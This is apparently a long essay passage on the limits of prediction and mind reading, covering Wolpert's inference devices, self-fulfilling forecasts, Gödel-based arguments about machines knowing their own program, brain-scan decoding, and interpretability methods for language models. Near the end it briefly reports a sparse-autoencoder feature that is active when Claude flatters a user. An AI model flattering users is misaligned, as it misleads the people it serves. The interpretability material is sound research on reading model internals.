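Wolpert shows that the problem remains even if the device is asked only about the outside world. Suppose the world is deterministic and the device answers at eleven o'clock, lighting its lamp for yes and leaving it dark for no. The laws of physics determine what each possible state of the world with the lamp lit at eleven leads to at noon. The device is asked whether the world at noon will be in none of these later states. The question seems to be about noon, but the correct answer is yes only if the lamp is dark at eleven. No setup can guarantee the right answer, even one that includes the right answer in the program.

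A second device may be able to answer the question that the first cannot. Someone could then build a third device to choose between them, but the three together are also an inference device, so there is a question they cannot answer either.

### Why two devices can't infer each other

One device can infer another's answers. Suppose one device is in the kitchen and another is in the cellar, each with a two-position dial and a lamp. In the grid below, "same" means both lamps are lit or both are dark, and "different" means only one is lit.

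| | Cellar dial at 1 | Cellar dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen dial at 1 | same | same |
| Kitchen dial at 2 | different | different |

The kitchen lamp gives the correct answer to "Is the cellar lamp lit?" when the kitchen dial is at 1, and to "Is the cellar lamp dark?" when the dial is at 2. The kitchen device therefore infers the cellar device, whatever the cellar dial's setting.

For the cellar device to infer the kitchen device, it would need one column that said "same" all the way down and another that said "different" all the way down. But every column crosses the kitchen's row of "same" and its row of "different". A larger grid wouldn't help. (Wolpert makes the point with a grid of yellow and purple particles that can each point up or down.)

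The argument needs every box in the grid to be possible. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if each setup of one can occur together with each setup of the other. He proves that two distinguishable devices can't weakly infer each other:

1. Suppose the kitchen device infers the cellar device. Some kitchen setup must then guarantee a correct answer to "Is the cellar's answer yes?" With that setup, the kitchen's answer always equals the cellar's.
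2. Suppose the cellar device also infers the kitchen device. Some cellar setup must then guarantee a correct answer to "Is the kitchen's answer no?" With that setup, the cellar's answer is always the opposite of the kitchen's.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in at least one possible history.
4. In that history the two answers would have to be both equal and opposite, which is impossible.

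When both devices have these setups, exactly one of them is wrong. If both output yes, for example, the kitchen device is right that the cellar device outputs yes, but the cellar device is wrong that the kitchen device outputs no.

Wolpert suggests that we could think of a device as having free will if the setups of other devices never restrict its own. At most one device in a group of such devices can infer all the others. He calls this, partly as a joke, a "monotheism theorem". Scriven had already remarked that his own argument allowed only one all-knowing god.

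### What these theorems leave open

The two devices can infer each other if their setups aren't independent. Suppose a rod connects the dials so they always point to the same number. If the lamps always agree at 1 and always differ at 2, each lamp can answer both questions about the other. The rod rules out the combinations that caused the contradiction.

Three devices can even infer one another in a ring, although any two of their dials can be set independently. Suppose each device's answer matches the next one's if its dial is at 1 and is the opposite if its dial is at 2. Going round the ring must lead back to the starting answer, so the number of reversals must be even. This works if a mechanism sets the third dial so that none or two of the dials are at 2. If all three dials were independent, they could all be at 2, and the ring would be impossible because the answer would reverse three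 times.

A device can also be right most of the time. Wolpert measures a device's accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance, choosing the best setup for each question and averaging over the questions. If two devices have dials that each have two equally likely and statistically independent positions, the product of their accuracies in inferring each other is at most 1/4. Both could therefore score 1/2, for instance by always answering one question correctly and guessing the other, which would make them right three-quarters of the time on average. But if one device were perfect, the other could do no better than guess.

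Most important for the thesis, Wolpert proves that for any given quantity, including another device's answers, there is a device that can infer it. No single device can infer everything, but the thesis doesn't require that.

An observer who reads a mind and says nothing may avoid the problem of reactions. If she records that a man believes nobody has planned a party for his birthday, the record is correct as long as he doesn't see it, but may become false once he reads it. She could also report what he believed before he read the record, since his reaction can't change that.

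This doesn't remove Wolpert's limits, because his devices can fail to infer each other even if neither announces anything. But if the man isn't also trying to infer the observer's answers, the observer needs only one-way inference, which the theorem allows.

In a footnote, Wolpert says that MacKay's 1960 paper and Popper's chapter "The impossibility of self-prediction" from *The Open Universe* reached conclusions similar to his, but were informal and dealt only with prediction. He objects to MacKay's claim that a prediction about someone's future can't allow for the effect of that person learning it. Engineers who design adaptive controllers do allow for such effects, as do Bellman's equations, a standard way of planning a series of decisions. Wolpert also calls two of Popper's assumptions formally meaningless, along with Popper's idea of "structurally identical predictors".

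His criticism of MacKay's general claim is right, because a forecaster can sometimes work out how people will react and choose a forecast that their reaction makes true. But this doesn't refute MacKay's narrower point that a person who disbelieves such a forecast may not be making a mistake.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Two papers from 1954 showed how to find such a forecast. "The Predictability of Social Events", by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, covered social events in general, such as prices. Herbert Simon's "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions" covered elections. A bandwagon effect draws voters to the candidate who seems likely to win, and an underdog effect draws them to the one who seems likely to lose.

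Suppose a candidate's vote share is 80% minus half the share a published poll forecasts for her. If the poll forecasts 80%, many of her supporters stay home or switch to her opponent, and she gets 40%.

| Published forecast | Actual vote |
|---|---|
| 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |

To find the last line, the pollster needs a forecast *f* that equals the result it produces. That means *f* = 0.8 − 0.5*f*, so 1.5*f* = 0.8 and *f* is about 0.533. Voters react to this forecast as before, and their reaction produces the forecast result.

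At least one forecast like this exists if the vote changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. The actual vote can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the resulting vote at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Scriven objected that the vote may jump at 50%, because that is where a poll changes the predicted winner. If the candidate gets 55% when the poll puts her at 50% or less, and 45% when it puts her higher, no published figure is correct. He also pointed out that the pollster succeeds only by knowing two things the voters don't: how they would have voted without a poll and how a poll affects them. Someone rich enough to find out both could foil an exact prediction.

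I think his first objection is the stronger one because it identifies the condition the method needs. How often voters behave like this is a question for election research.

The lamp with two buttons poses the same problem as Scriven's voters. Its forecaster can choose only "on" or "off", and the lamp does the opposite of whichever is chosen. No intermediate forecast exists that could match the result.

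### Forecasting with probabilities

If the forecaster can announce a probability and the lamp can behave randomly, some forecast between 0% and 100% may be correct. Suppose the lamp comes on with probability 1 − *p* when she gives it a probability *p* of coming on. A forecast of 90% is then wrong, because the lamp comes on only 10% of the time, but a forecast of 50% is correct.

Scriven thought that an avoider could falsify forecasts of this kind too. He proposed that if the predictor says the avoider will make a certain sort of choice *r*% of the time, the avoider should make it (100 − *r*)% of the time. But this is the lamp's rule, and it makes a forecast of 50% come true. The avoider could still defeat the predictor with a rule that jumps. For example, a lamp that always comes on when the forecast is 50% or less, and never when it is higher, makes every forecast wrong. A correct forecast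 exists only if the lamp can also behave randomly at the point where its behaviour would otherwise jump.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano developed this idea in "Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" (2015). An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. These programs can toss coins and consult the same oracle while they run. A program might query the oracle about whether it, or another program, will output 1 with probability above one half.

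For programs that always finish, a reflective oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold in the question and no if it is below. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer randomly.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will turn on a lamp with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Always returning yes would be wrong, because the program would never turn on the lamp. Always returning no would also be wrong, because the program would always turn it on. The oracle therefore returns yes half the time. The program then turns on the lamp with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

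Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can follow these rules for all such programs at once. Two equally capable programs can then query the oracle about each other without contradiction. Each obtains the probabilities of the other's actions but not the results of the other's coin tosses.

No ordinary program could answer all the questions the oracle answers, so the two equals can reason about each other only with the help of something more powerful than either of them.

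### What Ann can believe about Bob

Beliefs can conflict in a similar way even if nobody acts on them. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler gave an example in "An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games" (2006). They say that Bob *assumes* something about Ann if it is his strongest belief about her, so that everything else he believes about her follows from it. Their paradox is this:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

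Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong, and that she is right about her own beliefs. If she does believe that his assumption is wrong, then the assumption, as she sees it, is correct, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't believe that it is wrong, then the assumption, as she sees it, attributes to her a belief she lacks, so she does believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann and Bob can't have these beliefs.

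To turn this into a theorem, Brandenburger and Keisler gave Ann and Bob each a set of possible states. In each of her states, Ann considers only some of Bob's states possible. She assumes a statement about Bob if it is true in exactly those states. Bob's assumptions about Ann are defined the same way.

A model is complete for a language if, for each statement about Bob that the language can express, Ann has a state in which she assumes it, and likewise for Bob's assumptions about Ann. Only statements that are true in at least one of the other person's states count. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete for its own first-order language, excluding trivial models in which someone never rules anything out. This language can describe which states each person considers possible and combine such statements using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

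For finite minds, counting alone rules out a slightly stronger kind of completeness, in which each person can assume any non-empty set of the other's states. If Bob has three states, they form seven non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least seven states. Seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so Bob would need at least 127 states instead of three. The theorem also rules out completeness with infinitely many states, even if Ann and Bob only had to be able to assume what first-order sentences can express.

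Some complete models exist. Brandenburger and Keisler found models that are complete for a language with "and", "or", "every" and "some" but no "not". Such a language can't express the thought that Bob's assumption is wrong. Game theorists had also built complete models in which beliefs are probabilities. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir described one in 1985. Each person in it has infinitely many states, including one for every probability distribution over the other's states and the facts of the game. There are no more of these distributions than states, so counting doesn't rule this out.

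A one-sided model can be complete even without these restrictions. If Bob has three states and Ann has seven, each of her states can correspond to a different non-empty set of his. She can then assume anything that is true of him in at least one of his states, while he can make only three assumptions about her. A reader outside the model, with enough memory for all ten states, can list every set of Ann's states that Bob cannot assume.

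## Whether a machine can know which machine it is

A program can contain its own text without anything that identifies the text as its own. For example, a robot might have its complete program in memory among the programs of a thousand other robots. To know which machine it is, the robot would have to pick out its own program and have good grounds for its choice.

A theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 led to much of the debate about whether a machine can know which machine it is. Some philosophers have taken the theorem to show that people aren't machines.

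### A system that cannot vouch for itself

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a mechanical procedure can check any supposed proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, "enough" means roughly adding and multiplying whole numbers, together with some mathematical induction. The theory of addition alone is too weak for the theorem to apply.

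The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Give every sentence and every proof a number, so that statements about numbers can also describe what the system proves.
2. Construct a sentence H that amounts to "no proof in this system ends in H".
3. If the system proved H, it could check that proof and so also prove that H has one, which contradicts H. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove H, and H is true.
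4. The system can go through step 3 itself, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then H". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove H, which step 3 rules out.

The theorem limits only what a system can prove about itself. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, can't prove its own consistency, but a stronger system can prove it consistent. As Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, proving the stronger system consistent requires a third, and so on.

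### Lucas against the machine

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's work that no machine could be a complete model of a mind. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has four steps:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the sentences the machine can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it can't produce its own Gödel sentence, H.
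3. A mind can see that H is true.
4. So for every machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine can't.

Adding H to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

The third step is the disputed one. Gödel showed that H is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that much too. To go further, the mind has to know that the machine is consistent, which can be very hard. Suppose a machine's axioms are those of Peano arithmetic plus Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. If the conjecture is false, the machine can find an exception and contradict itself. If it is true, the machine is consistent. Anyone who could always see whether a machine was consistent could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture. (Koellner makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis.)

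If the mind is a machine, the consistency in question is its own, and Lucas thought a mind could reasonably assert that it is consistent. People contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them. Every sentence is a theorem in an inconsistent formal system, but people aren't willing to say just anything. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

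These are good reasons for confidence, but they aren't a proof, and a machine that corrected its own mistakes could have the same reasons. Lucas himself pointed out that informal set theory seemed safe until it turned out to be inconsistent.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf (1967) pressed this objection with a machine he called Maud. He argued that Lucas can't derive H from Maud's axioms any more than she can. If informal arguments are allowed, Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Maud from convincing herself of H in the same way, as long as she doesn't count her conviction as one of her proofs.

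Lucas accepted in his reply, *Satan stultified* (1968), that the argument needed philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones. He said he was offering a method for refuting any particular machine a mechanist might propose, not a direct proof about all machines. But Benacerraf had already pointed out that a human mechanist may be able to propose only fairly simple machines. Refuting all of those would leave open the possibility that a person is a machine too complicated for anyone to propose.

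### Benacerraf's weaker conclusion

Benacerraf thought that Gödel's theorems did show something about a person who is a machine. Suppose someone gives a woman the full program of a machine that proves theorems. Benacerraf showed that these three things can't all be true:

- She can prove that the machine has enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
- She can prove that everything the machine proves is something she can prove too.
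- The machine can prove everything she can.

She can't prove anything false, and she knows this. If she can also prove that the machine's theorems are all among her own, she can prove that the machine is consistent. If the machine can prove everything she can, it can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is then inconsistent, so it proves falsehoods. Since its theorems are all among hers, she can prove those falsehoods too, which contradicts the assumption that she can't prove anything false.

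So she might be a machine but be unable to establish which one. Benacerraf noticed that the same applies to any other machine with her program. If two robots come off the same production line, one can read every line of the other's program, but it can't prove both that its twin can do arithmetic and that it can match all its twin's proofs.

Gödel himself acknowledged this possibility in a 1951 lecture. He said that a finite rule might produce all the mathematics that people can ever prove, but that we could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. He concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve.

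In an appendix, Benacerraf admitted that his own premises led to a paradox, which the sentence "I can't prove this sentence" illustrates. I can prove only truths, so if I could prove the sentence, it would be true, and I couldn't prove it. I therefore can't prove it. But that is what the sentence says, so I seem to have just proved it. His conclusion needed an account of knowledge that didn't produce this paradox.

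### Knowing that there is a program, and knowing which

The logician William Reinhardt worked on such an account in the 1980s. It makes four assumptions about an ideal knower:

- It knows every truth of pure logic.
- If it knows A, and knows that A implies B, it knows B.
- Whatever it knows is true.
- If it knows A, it knows that it knows A.

It also knows that these four principles and the axioms of Peano arithmetic hold. Here "knows", like "not", attaches to a sentence to make a longer one. This prevents Benacerraf's paradox, because the language has no direct way to form the sentence "This sentence is not known."

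But the paradox returns if the knower learns its own program. Suppose it knows that program 17 lists exactly the sentences it knows. Gödel's method gives a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "program 17 never lists G". The knower can then reason as follows:

1. If I know G, then G is true, because whatever I know is true.
2. If I know G, then program 17 lists it, so G is false.
3. So I don't know G, and program 17 never lists it.
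4. That is what G amounts to, so G is true.

The knower has now derived G from things it knows, so it knows G. But it has also derived that it doesn't know G, and whatever it knows is true. This is a contradiction, so no ideal knower of this kind can know its own program.

Reinhardt also proved that these assumptions are consistent with the knower being a machine. He conjectured that they are even consistent with the knower knowing that it is a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Such a knower would know that it is some machine without knowing which one, just as a woman can know that someone at a party took her coat without knowing who. Koellner concludes that no argument from these assumptions alone can establish that the mind isn't a machine. Carlson's result shows only that the assumptions allow a machine of this kind, not that any actual mind is one.

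### A machine that knows its own code

The result changes if the knower doesn't know that everything it knows is true. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a machine that lacks this knowledge but meets Reinhardt's other assumptions. Everything the machine knows is in fact true, and it knows exactly which program lists its knowledge.

To build the machine, Alexander began with a set of axioms for each number *n*. They include arithmetic, the principles of knowledge other than truthfulness, and the claim that the machine knows exactly what program *n* lists. For each *n*, some program lists everything that follows from these axioms. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text, there is a number *n* for which program *n* itself lists everything that follows from the axioms for *n*. The claim about the machine's knowledge is then true.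 The other axioms are also true, so everything the machine derives is true.

This machine can't take the first step in the argument about G, because it doesn't know that if it knew G, G would be true. G is true, but the machine never learns it.

| Does it know that whatever it knows is true? | Does it know that it is a machine? | Does it know which one? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | impossible (Reinhardt) |
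| yes | yes | no | possible (Carlson) |
| no | yes | yes | possible (Alexander) |

A machine could fail to know that what it knows is true, even though nobody can know a falsehood. Once the machine has identified its knowledge with the output of program 17, the assumption that its knowledge is true becomes the claim that program 17 never lists a falsehood. A cautious machine might well doubt such a substantial claim about a piece of software.

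### Minds that run out of paper

All these theorems concern idealised reasoners. Koellner says he isn't considering actual human minds, and notes that most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Lucas's machine can go on proving theorems for ever unless it wears out. Benacerraf remarked that any actual person's output is "finite, very finite", but set the point aside.

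A machine with fixed memory can't meet Reinhardt's assumptions. Suppose such a machine answers "yes" to the sentences it knows and "no" to all others. It must either miss some consequences of the axioms of arithmetic or accept some falsehoods, because no mechanical method that answers every sentence can avoid both. Reinhardt's theorem therefore doesn't show that the machine can't know its own program.

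Gödel's theorem still has some bearing on finite minds. If the rules of Peano arithmetic are consistent, a student who follows them will never prove that they are, because no such proof exists within those rules. But she could prove that no proof of up to a million symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many such proofs and the system can check them one by one. In 1986 the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that much shorter proofs of such statements exist. These proofs still get longer as the symbol limit rises, so a finite mind might run out of memory before it could prove that it would never contradict itself, even though a proof exists.

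A robot can also learn which program it has without proving anything. It might read the serial number on its case, look up the program in the manufacturer's catalogue and check it against its own chips. Its evidence would be as good as an engineer's. If it was also confident that its proofs were sound, it could conclude that its Gödel sentence was very probably true. Like Maud, it would have a problem only if it counted this conclusion as one of its proofs.

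Lucas objected that a machine can't take its own performance into account without becoming a different machine, the old one with a new part. But a robot that copies its program into spare memory changes only its state and still runs the same program.

### What another machine can know

These results don't prevent a different observer from knowing a machine's program. In his dissertation, Alexander described infinite families of machines, ordered so that any chain of ever-earlier machines ends. In one family, each machine knows the exact programs of all the earlier machines and knows that they are truthful. It also knows that it is truthful and that every machine in the family has some program.

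Two machines that meet Reinhardt's other assumptions can't each know the other's program and know that the other is truthful. If Ann and Bob did, Ann could work out from Bob's program that he knew hers and knew that she was truthful. Since she would also know that Bob was truthful, she could conclude that he was right about both. She would then know her own program and her own truthfulness, which Reinhardt proved impossible.

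The thesis that a capable observer could read any finite mind requires less than this, because the observer doesn't have to show that the mind is truthful or even consistent. If she finds that it believes 68 + 57 is 5, she can record that belief correctly without sharing it. She might need to judge whether the mind is generally reliable to interpret it, but she doesn't need to prove that it never goes wrong.

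### Hayek's appeal to Gödel

Hayek argued that no brain could fully explain its equal. In "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility" (1962), he also suggested that Gödel's theorem was a special case of a wider principle that conscious thought always depends on some rules we can't state.

The theorem doesn't support this principle. A system of arithmetic can state all its own axioms and rules, and Gödel's proof depends on its doing so. But the system can't prove that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Alexander's machine knows its whole program, and Gödel's theorem still applies to it.

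Hayek was also writing about brains, which produce finitely many thoughts and can be examined by other people. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a psychologist could not find the rules that stay hidden from the person who follows them.

Hayek thought that a brain would need a more complex one to explain it in full. This loosely resembles the fact that Peano arithmetic needs a stronger system to prove its consistency. But the stronger system isn't needed to state the rules of Peano arithmetic, so Hayek's claim has to rest on his argument about complexity.

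## What has been read so far from brains and language models

Neuroscientists have had some success in finding out what other people have in mind. In a simple type of experiment dating from 2001, volunteers in a brain scanner look at pictures of faces and houses. A program learns from scans labelled "face" or "house" and then correctly labels more than 90% of new scans.

Whether this counts as mind reading depends on the standard. Rathkopf and colleagues propose four conditions:

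1. The experimenters find out something the person has in mind.
2. They find it out from a prediction about the experiment, such as which picture she was looking at.
3. During the test, the prediction doesn't rely on her deliberately producing words or other agreed symbols.
4. The program that makes the prediction receives only brain data.

The last condition excludes clues from behaviour. For example, if people press a button faster when they see a familiar object, the program can't use their reaction times. The third condition applies only to the test, so volunteers may describe their thoughts while the program is learning.

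The experiment with faces and houses meets all four conditions, so on this standard neuroscientists have been reading minds for over twenty years. Others have called such results mere brain reading, because anyone could guess what the volunteer was thinking by glancing at the picture. Rathkopf and colleagues reply that some thoughts are harder to guess than others, but no particular level of difficulty separates brain reading from mind reading. They prefer to compare experiments on four scales:

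- Granularity is how many alternatives the program can tell apart.
- Generalisability is how much the test can differ from the training, for example by using new sentences or new people.
- Independence from the stimulus is how far the decoded content comes from the person and not from what the experimenters showed her.
- Independence from background knowledge is how far the prediction depends on brain data and not on what the program knew already. A fortune-teller who asks a client about "John" is relying on how many people know a John.

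They leave out accuracy because it can't exceed 100%, and some experiments have nearly reached that. A better experiment would have to improve in some other way.

Independence from the stimulus is especially hard to achieve, because experimenters who don't control what a person thinks about may not know whether the program is right. One team avoided this problem by having volunteers wear cameras that took pictures automatically for three weeks. Weeks later, the volunteers lay in a scanner and looked at pictures from their own cameras and from other people's. From the scans, a program identified almost perfectly which pictures showed a volunteer's own experiences. The pictures themselves didn't reveal this, so the program must have detected the effects of memory.

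Rathkopf and colleagues also argue that no experiment can ever decode every possible thought. A person looking at a chair can think "that's a chair", "that's a Barcelona chair", or something longer, so there is always a thought too fine-grained for the experiment. This is a good argument about experiments on people, but it doesn't apply to a mind with fixed memory, which has no room for ever longer thoughts.

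### Descriptions from brain scans

Early programs chose from a short list of labels. In "Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings" (2023), Jerry Tang and colleagues described a decoder that produced running text. Three people each spent 16 hours listening to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Blood flow changes so slowly that one scan can reflect more than 20 words, so the decoder couldn't pick them out one by one. It guessed and checked instead:

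1. During training, it learned to predict how a given person's brain would respond to any passage of text.
2. During the test, the early language model GPT-1 suggested several ways the text might continue.
3. The decoder predicted the brain's response to each suggestion.
4. It kept the suggestions whose predicted responses were closest to the actual scan, and repeated the process.

*The Capacity of Thought* (Marhoefer, 2026) describes this general approach as historically the most successful way to turn brain scans into text. It often recovered the gist of a sentence but not the words. When a listener heard that the speaker didn't have a driver's license yet, the decoder wrote that she had not even started to learn to drive. The language model made wrong guesses sound as fluent as right ones.

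The decoder also had some success when people imagined telling a story or watched films without sound. But they could defeat it by silently naming animals, and it did little better than chance when Tang's group trained it on other people's scans.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded brain scans of six people who watched or recalled short videos. For each person, he trained a separate decoder that turned a scan into the numbers a language model would use to represent the meaning of the video's caption. A second language model then suggested word changes to a description that began as a meaningless placeholder. In each round, the program kept the versions whose meaning was closest to the decoder's output. After 100 rounds, the result was usually a coherent sentence.

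Horikawa tested these sentences by comparing each one with 100 captions, only one of which belonged to the video. The closest match was the right caption about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. He averaged five scans for each test video, which made the scans unusually clear.

The second language model could have supplied the structure of these sentences by itself. If a scan showed only that a video involved a man, a dog and a ball, a language model might write that the man threw the ball, whatever had happened. Horikawa therefore shuffled the nouns in each description. The shuffled versions matched the decoded meaning less well than the originals and identified the right video less accurately. When he trained decoders on captions whose words were in random order, the same language model produced jumbled text. These results are good evidence that the scans contained information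 about who did what to whom. But the shuffled descriptions still identified many videos correctly, so much of the accuracy came from knowing what was in the videos.

Horikawa's decoders had learned only from the brain activity of people watching videos, but they could also describe videos that people were recalling. They still worked when he left out the brain areas that usually handle language, so they probably weren't just picking up captions that people were saying to themselves. By the standard of Rathkopf and colleagues, decoding recalled videos is more impressive than decoding watched ones, since nothing was on the screen to decode. But Horikawa still knew the right answers, because he had chosen which videos people should recall.

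Horikawa's method recovers something close to a proposition, such as that a bird is eating a snake. It doesn't recover the person's attitude to that proposition. Horikawa knew whether the person was seeing the scene or remembering it because he had told them which to do.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, is much faster than fMRI, but its signals are so noisy that single words are hard to recover. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) describes a method that first decodes the overall meaning of a sentence and then turns it into text. The paper reports better results for whole sentences than earlier methods. Like Tang's decoder, such a method can get the meaning roughly right without recovering the words.

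### Words that people say silently

Electrodes inside the brain give much clearer signals. Most early studies of imagined speech tested only whether a program could choose between a few options, according to the review *Imagined Speech Brain–Computer Interface* (2026). *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) went much further with four people who had lost all or most of their ability to speak. Each had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, including the movements of speech.

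Three of them silently said whole sentences that the researchers gave them. A decoder turned their brain activity into speech sounds, and a language model turned the sounds into likely words. For training, the researchers combined up to an hour of silent speech with earlier recordings of the same people trying to speak aloud. When the sentences used only 50 different words, the decoder got 14%, 24% and 33% of the words wrong for the three people. The researchers also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words with two of the three, and the error rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

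This could be very useful to people who can't speak, but it fails the third condition for mind reading because the participants were producing the words deliberately. Other experiments in the same study came closer. In one, a participant had to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move it, a decoder identified the direction of each arrow better than chance, although nobody had told her to put the directions into words.

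She was probably repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The signals became stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows as words, and the decoder detected nothing when she saw the three directions as a drawing, which is easier to remember as a picture. It also detected nothing when she had only one arrow to remember, even though the hand movement was the same, which suggests that the signals didn't come from planning the movement.

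In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. The language model didn't create this pattern, because in this test it could produce only number words, each independently of the one before.

The results were much poorer when people were free to think what they liked. When the researchers asked participants to think about a favourite film quotation, for example, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish it because they couldn't tell whether it matched what anyone was thinking.

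Their study did separate an attitude from its content in one simple case. Silently saying a word and trying to say it aloud produced similar patterns of activity, though the pattern for silent speech was weaker. Another difference in activity, much the same for every word, showed whether the person was trying to speak. A decoder could therefore identify the word and, separately, whether she intended to say it aloud.

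Hearing a word also produced a similar pattern. For one participant, a decoder identified which of seven words he was hearing with 92% accuracy. A pattern for "kite" may therefore mean that he is thinking the word, or only that he has heard someone say it.

### Probes and features

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, which is the number a unit takes on for a given input. They can also change any activation and run the network again. But they still have to work out what the activations represent.

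One method is to train a probe, a small program that learns to tell two kinds of activation apart. Chalmers describes a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained one probe to detect from the network's activations whether a black piece was on square e4, and trained others for the other squares.

A probe can find information in a part of the system that plays no role in using it. If the room stays cold for an hour, both of the heater controller's bits will show it, so a probe for "the room is cold" would do well on either. To find out which bit affects the controller's next decision, an engineer has to change them one at a time. Only flipping the reading bit changes what the heater does after the next tick.

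The researchers tested the Othello network in a similar way. They changed the activation that stood for a black piece on e4 into the one for a white piece, and the network began making moves that suited a white piece there. This is much stronger evidence that the network represents the board, because it satisfies both the information principle and the use principle.

Probes of this kind recover a whole proposition, which the network holds in something like the way people hold beliefs. But each probe tests for only one proposition, and someone has to know the right answers to train it. Those answers are easy to find for a board game, hard for most subjects, and harder still for goals, because nobody has an independent list of a network's goals. Some newer probes can detect a name and a country separately and then link them, as in "Greg lives in Italy", but only for sentences of a few fixed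 kinds.

Changing one answer also doesn't guarantee that the network has acquired a new belief. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Like Tom with his brother in Cleveland, the model lacked some beliefs that should have come with the new one.

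A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone choosing them in advance. It is a separate network trained to reproduce an activation after passing it through a very wide middle layer, where only a few units can be active at once. Training therefore tends to make each unit respond to a different feature. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million such units on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, with about 100 active at a time.

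One unit became active when Claude processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers turned this unit up, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. Just under half of the units had a discernible meaning, but that figure is less reliable because Claude did much of the interpreting. The autoencoder also lacked units for some concepts, including about half of London's boroughs.

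Most of these features seem to represent concepts, but some may not. One was active when Claude was flattering a user. It might represent the concept of flattery, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so it might instead be part of what makes Claude flatter people.

Chalmers concluded in January 2025 that neither probes nor autoencoders were close to producing a log of a system's thoughts. Probes could find only propositions that somebody had thought to test. Autoencoders could find unexpected concepts, but they didn't show how the concepts fitted together or whether the system believed or wanted anything.

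### A list of unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced another way of reading Claude models, which they call the Jacobian lens. It finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either at once or later in the text. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network, and calculate how a tiny change in its activation would alter the activation in the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points.
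2. Average this effect over many points in 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, *J*.
3. To read a particular activation *h*, calculate *WJh*, where *W* is the table that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for every word. (The full method also rescales the numbers.)
4. List the words with the highest scores.

The averaging removes effects that occur in only one text, leaving what the activation would usually lead the model to say, even if the model doesn't say it this time.

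For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and the lens showed the word "spider" in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation for "spider" with the part for "ant", Claude answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in two models and 54% in a smaller one.

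The part for "spider" might already have contained the answer 8, in which case the swap just replaced one answer with another. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Those swaps worked only in later layers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs.

Other swaps were less reliable. The researchers replaced one item with another of the same kind, such as France with China, in questions about capitals, languages and so on. The model gave the correct answer for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

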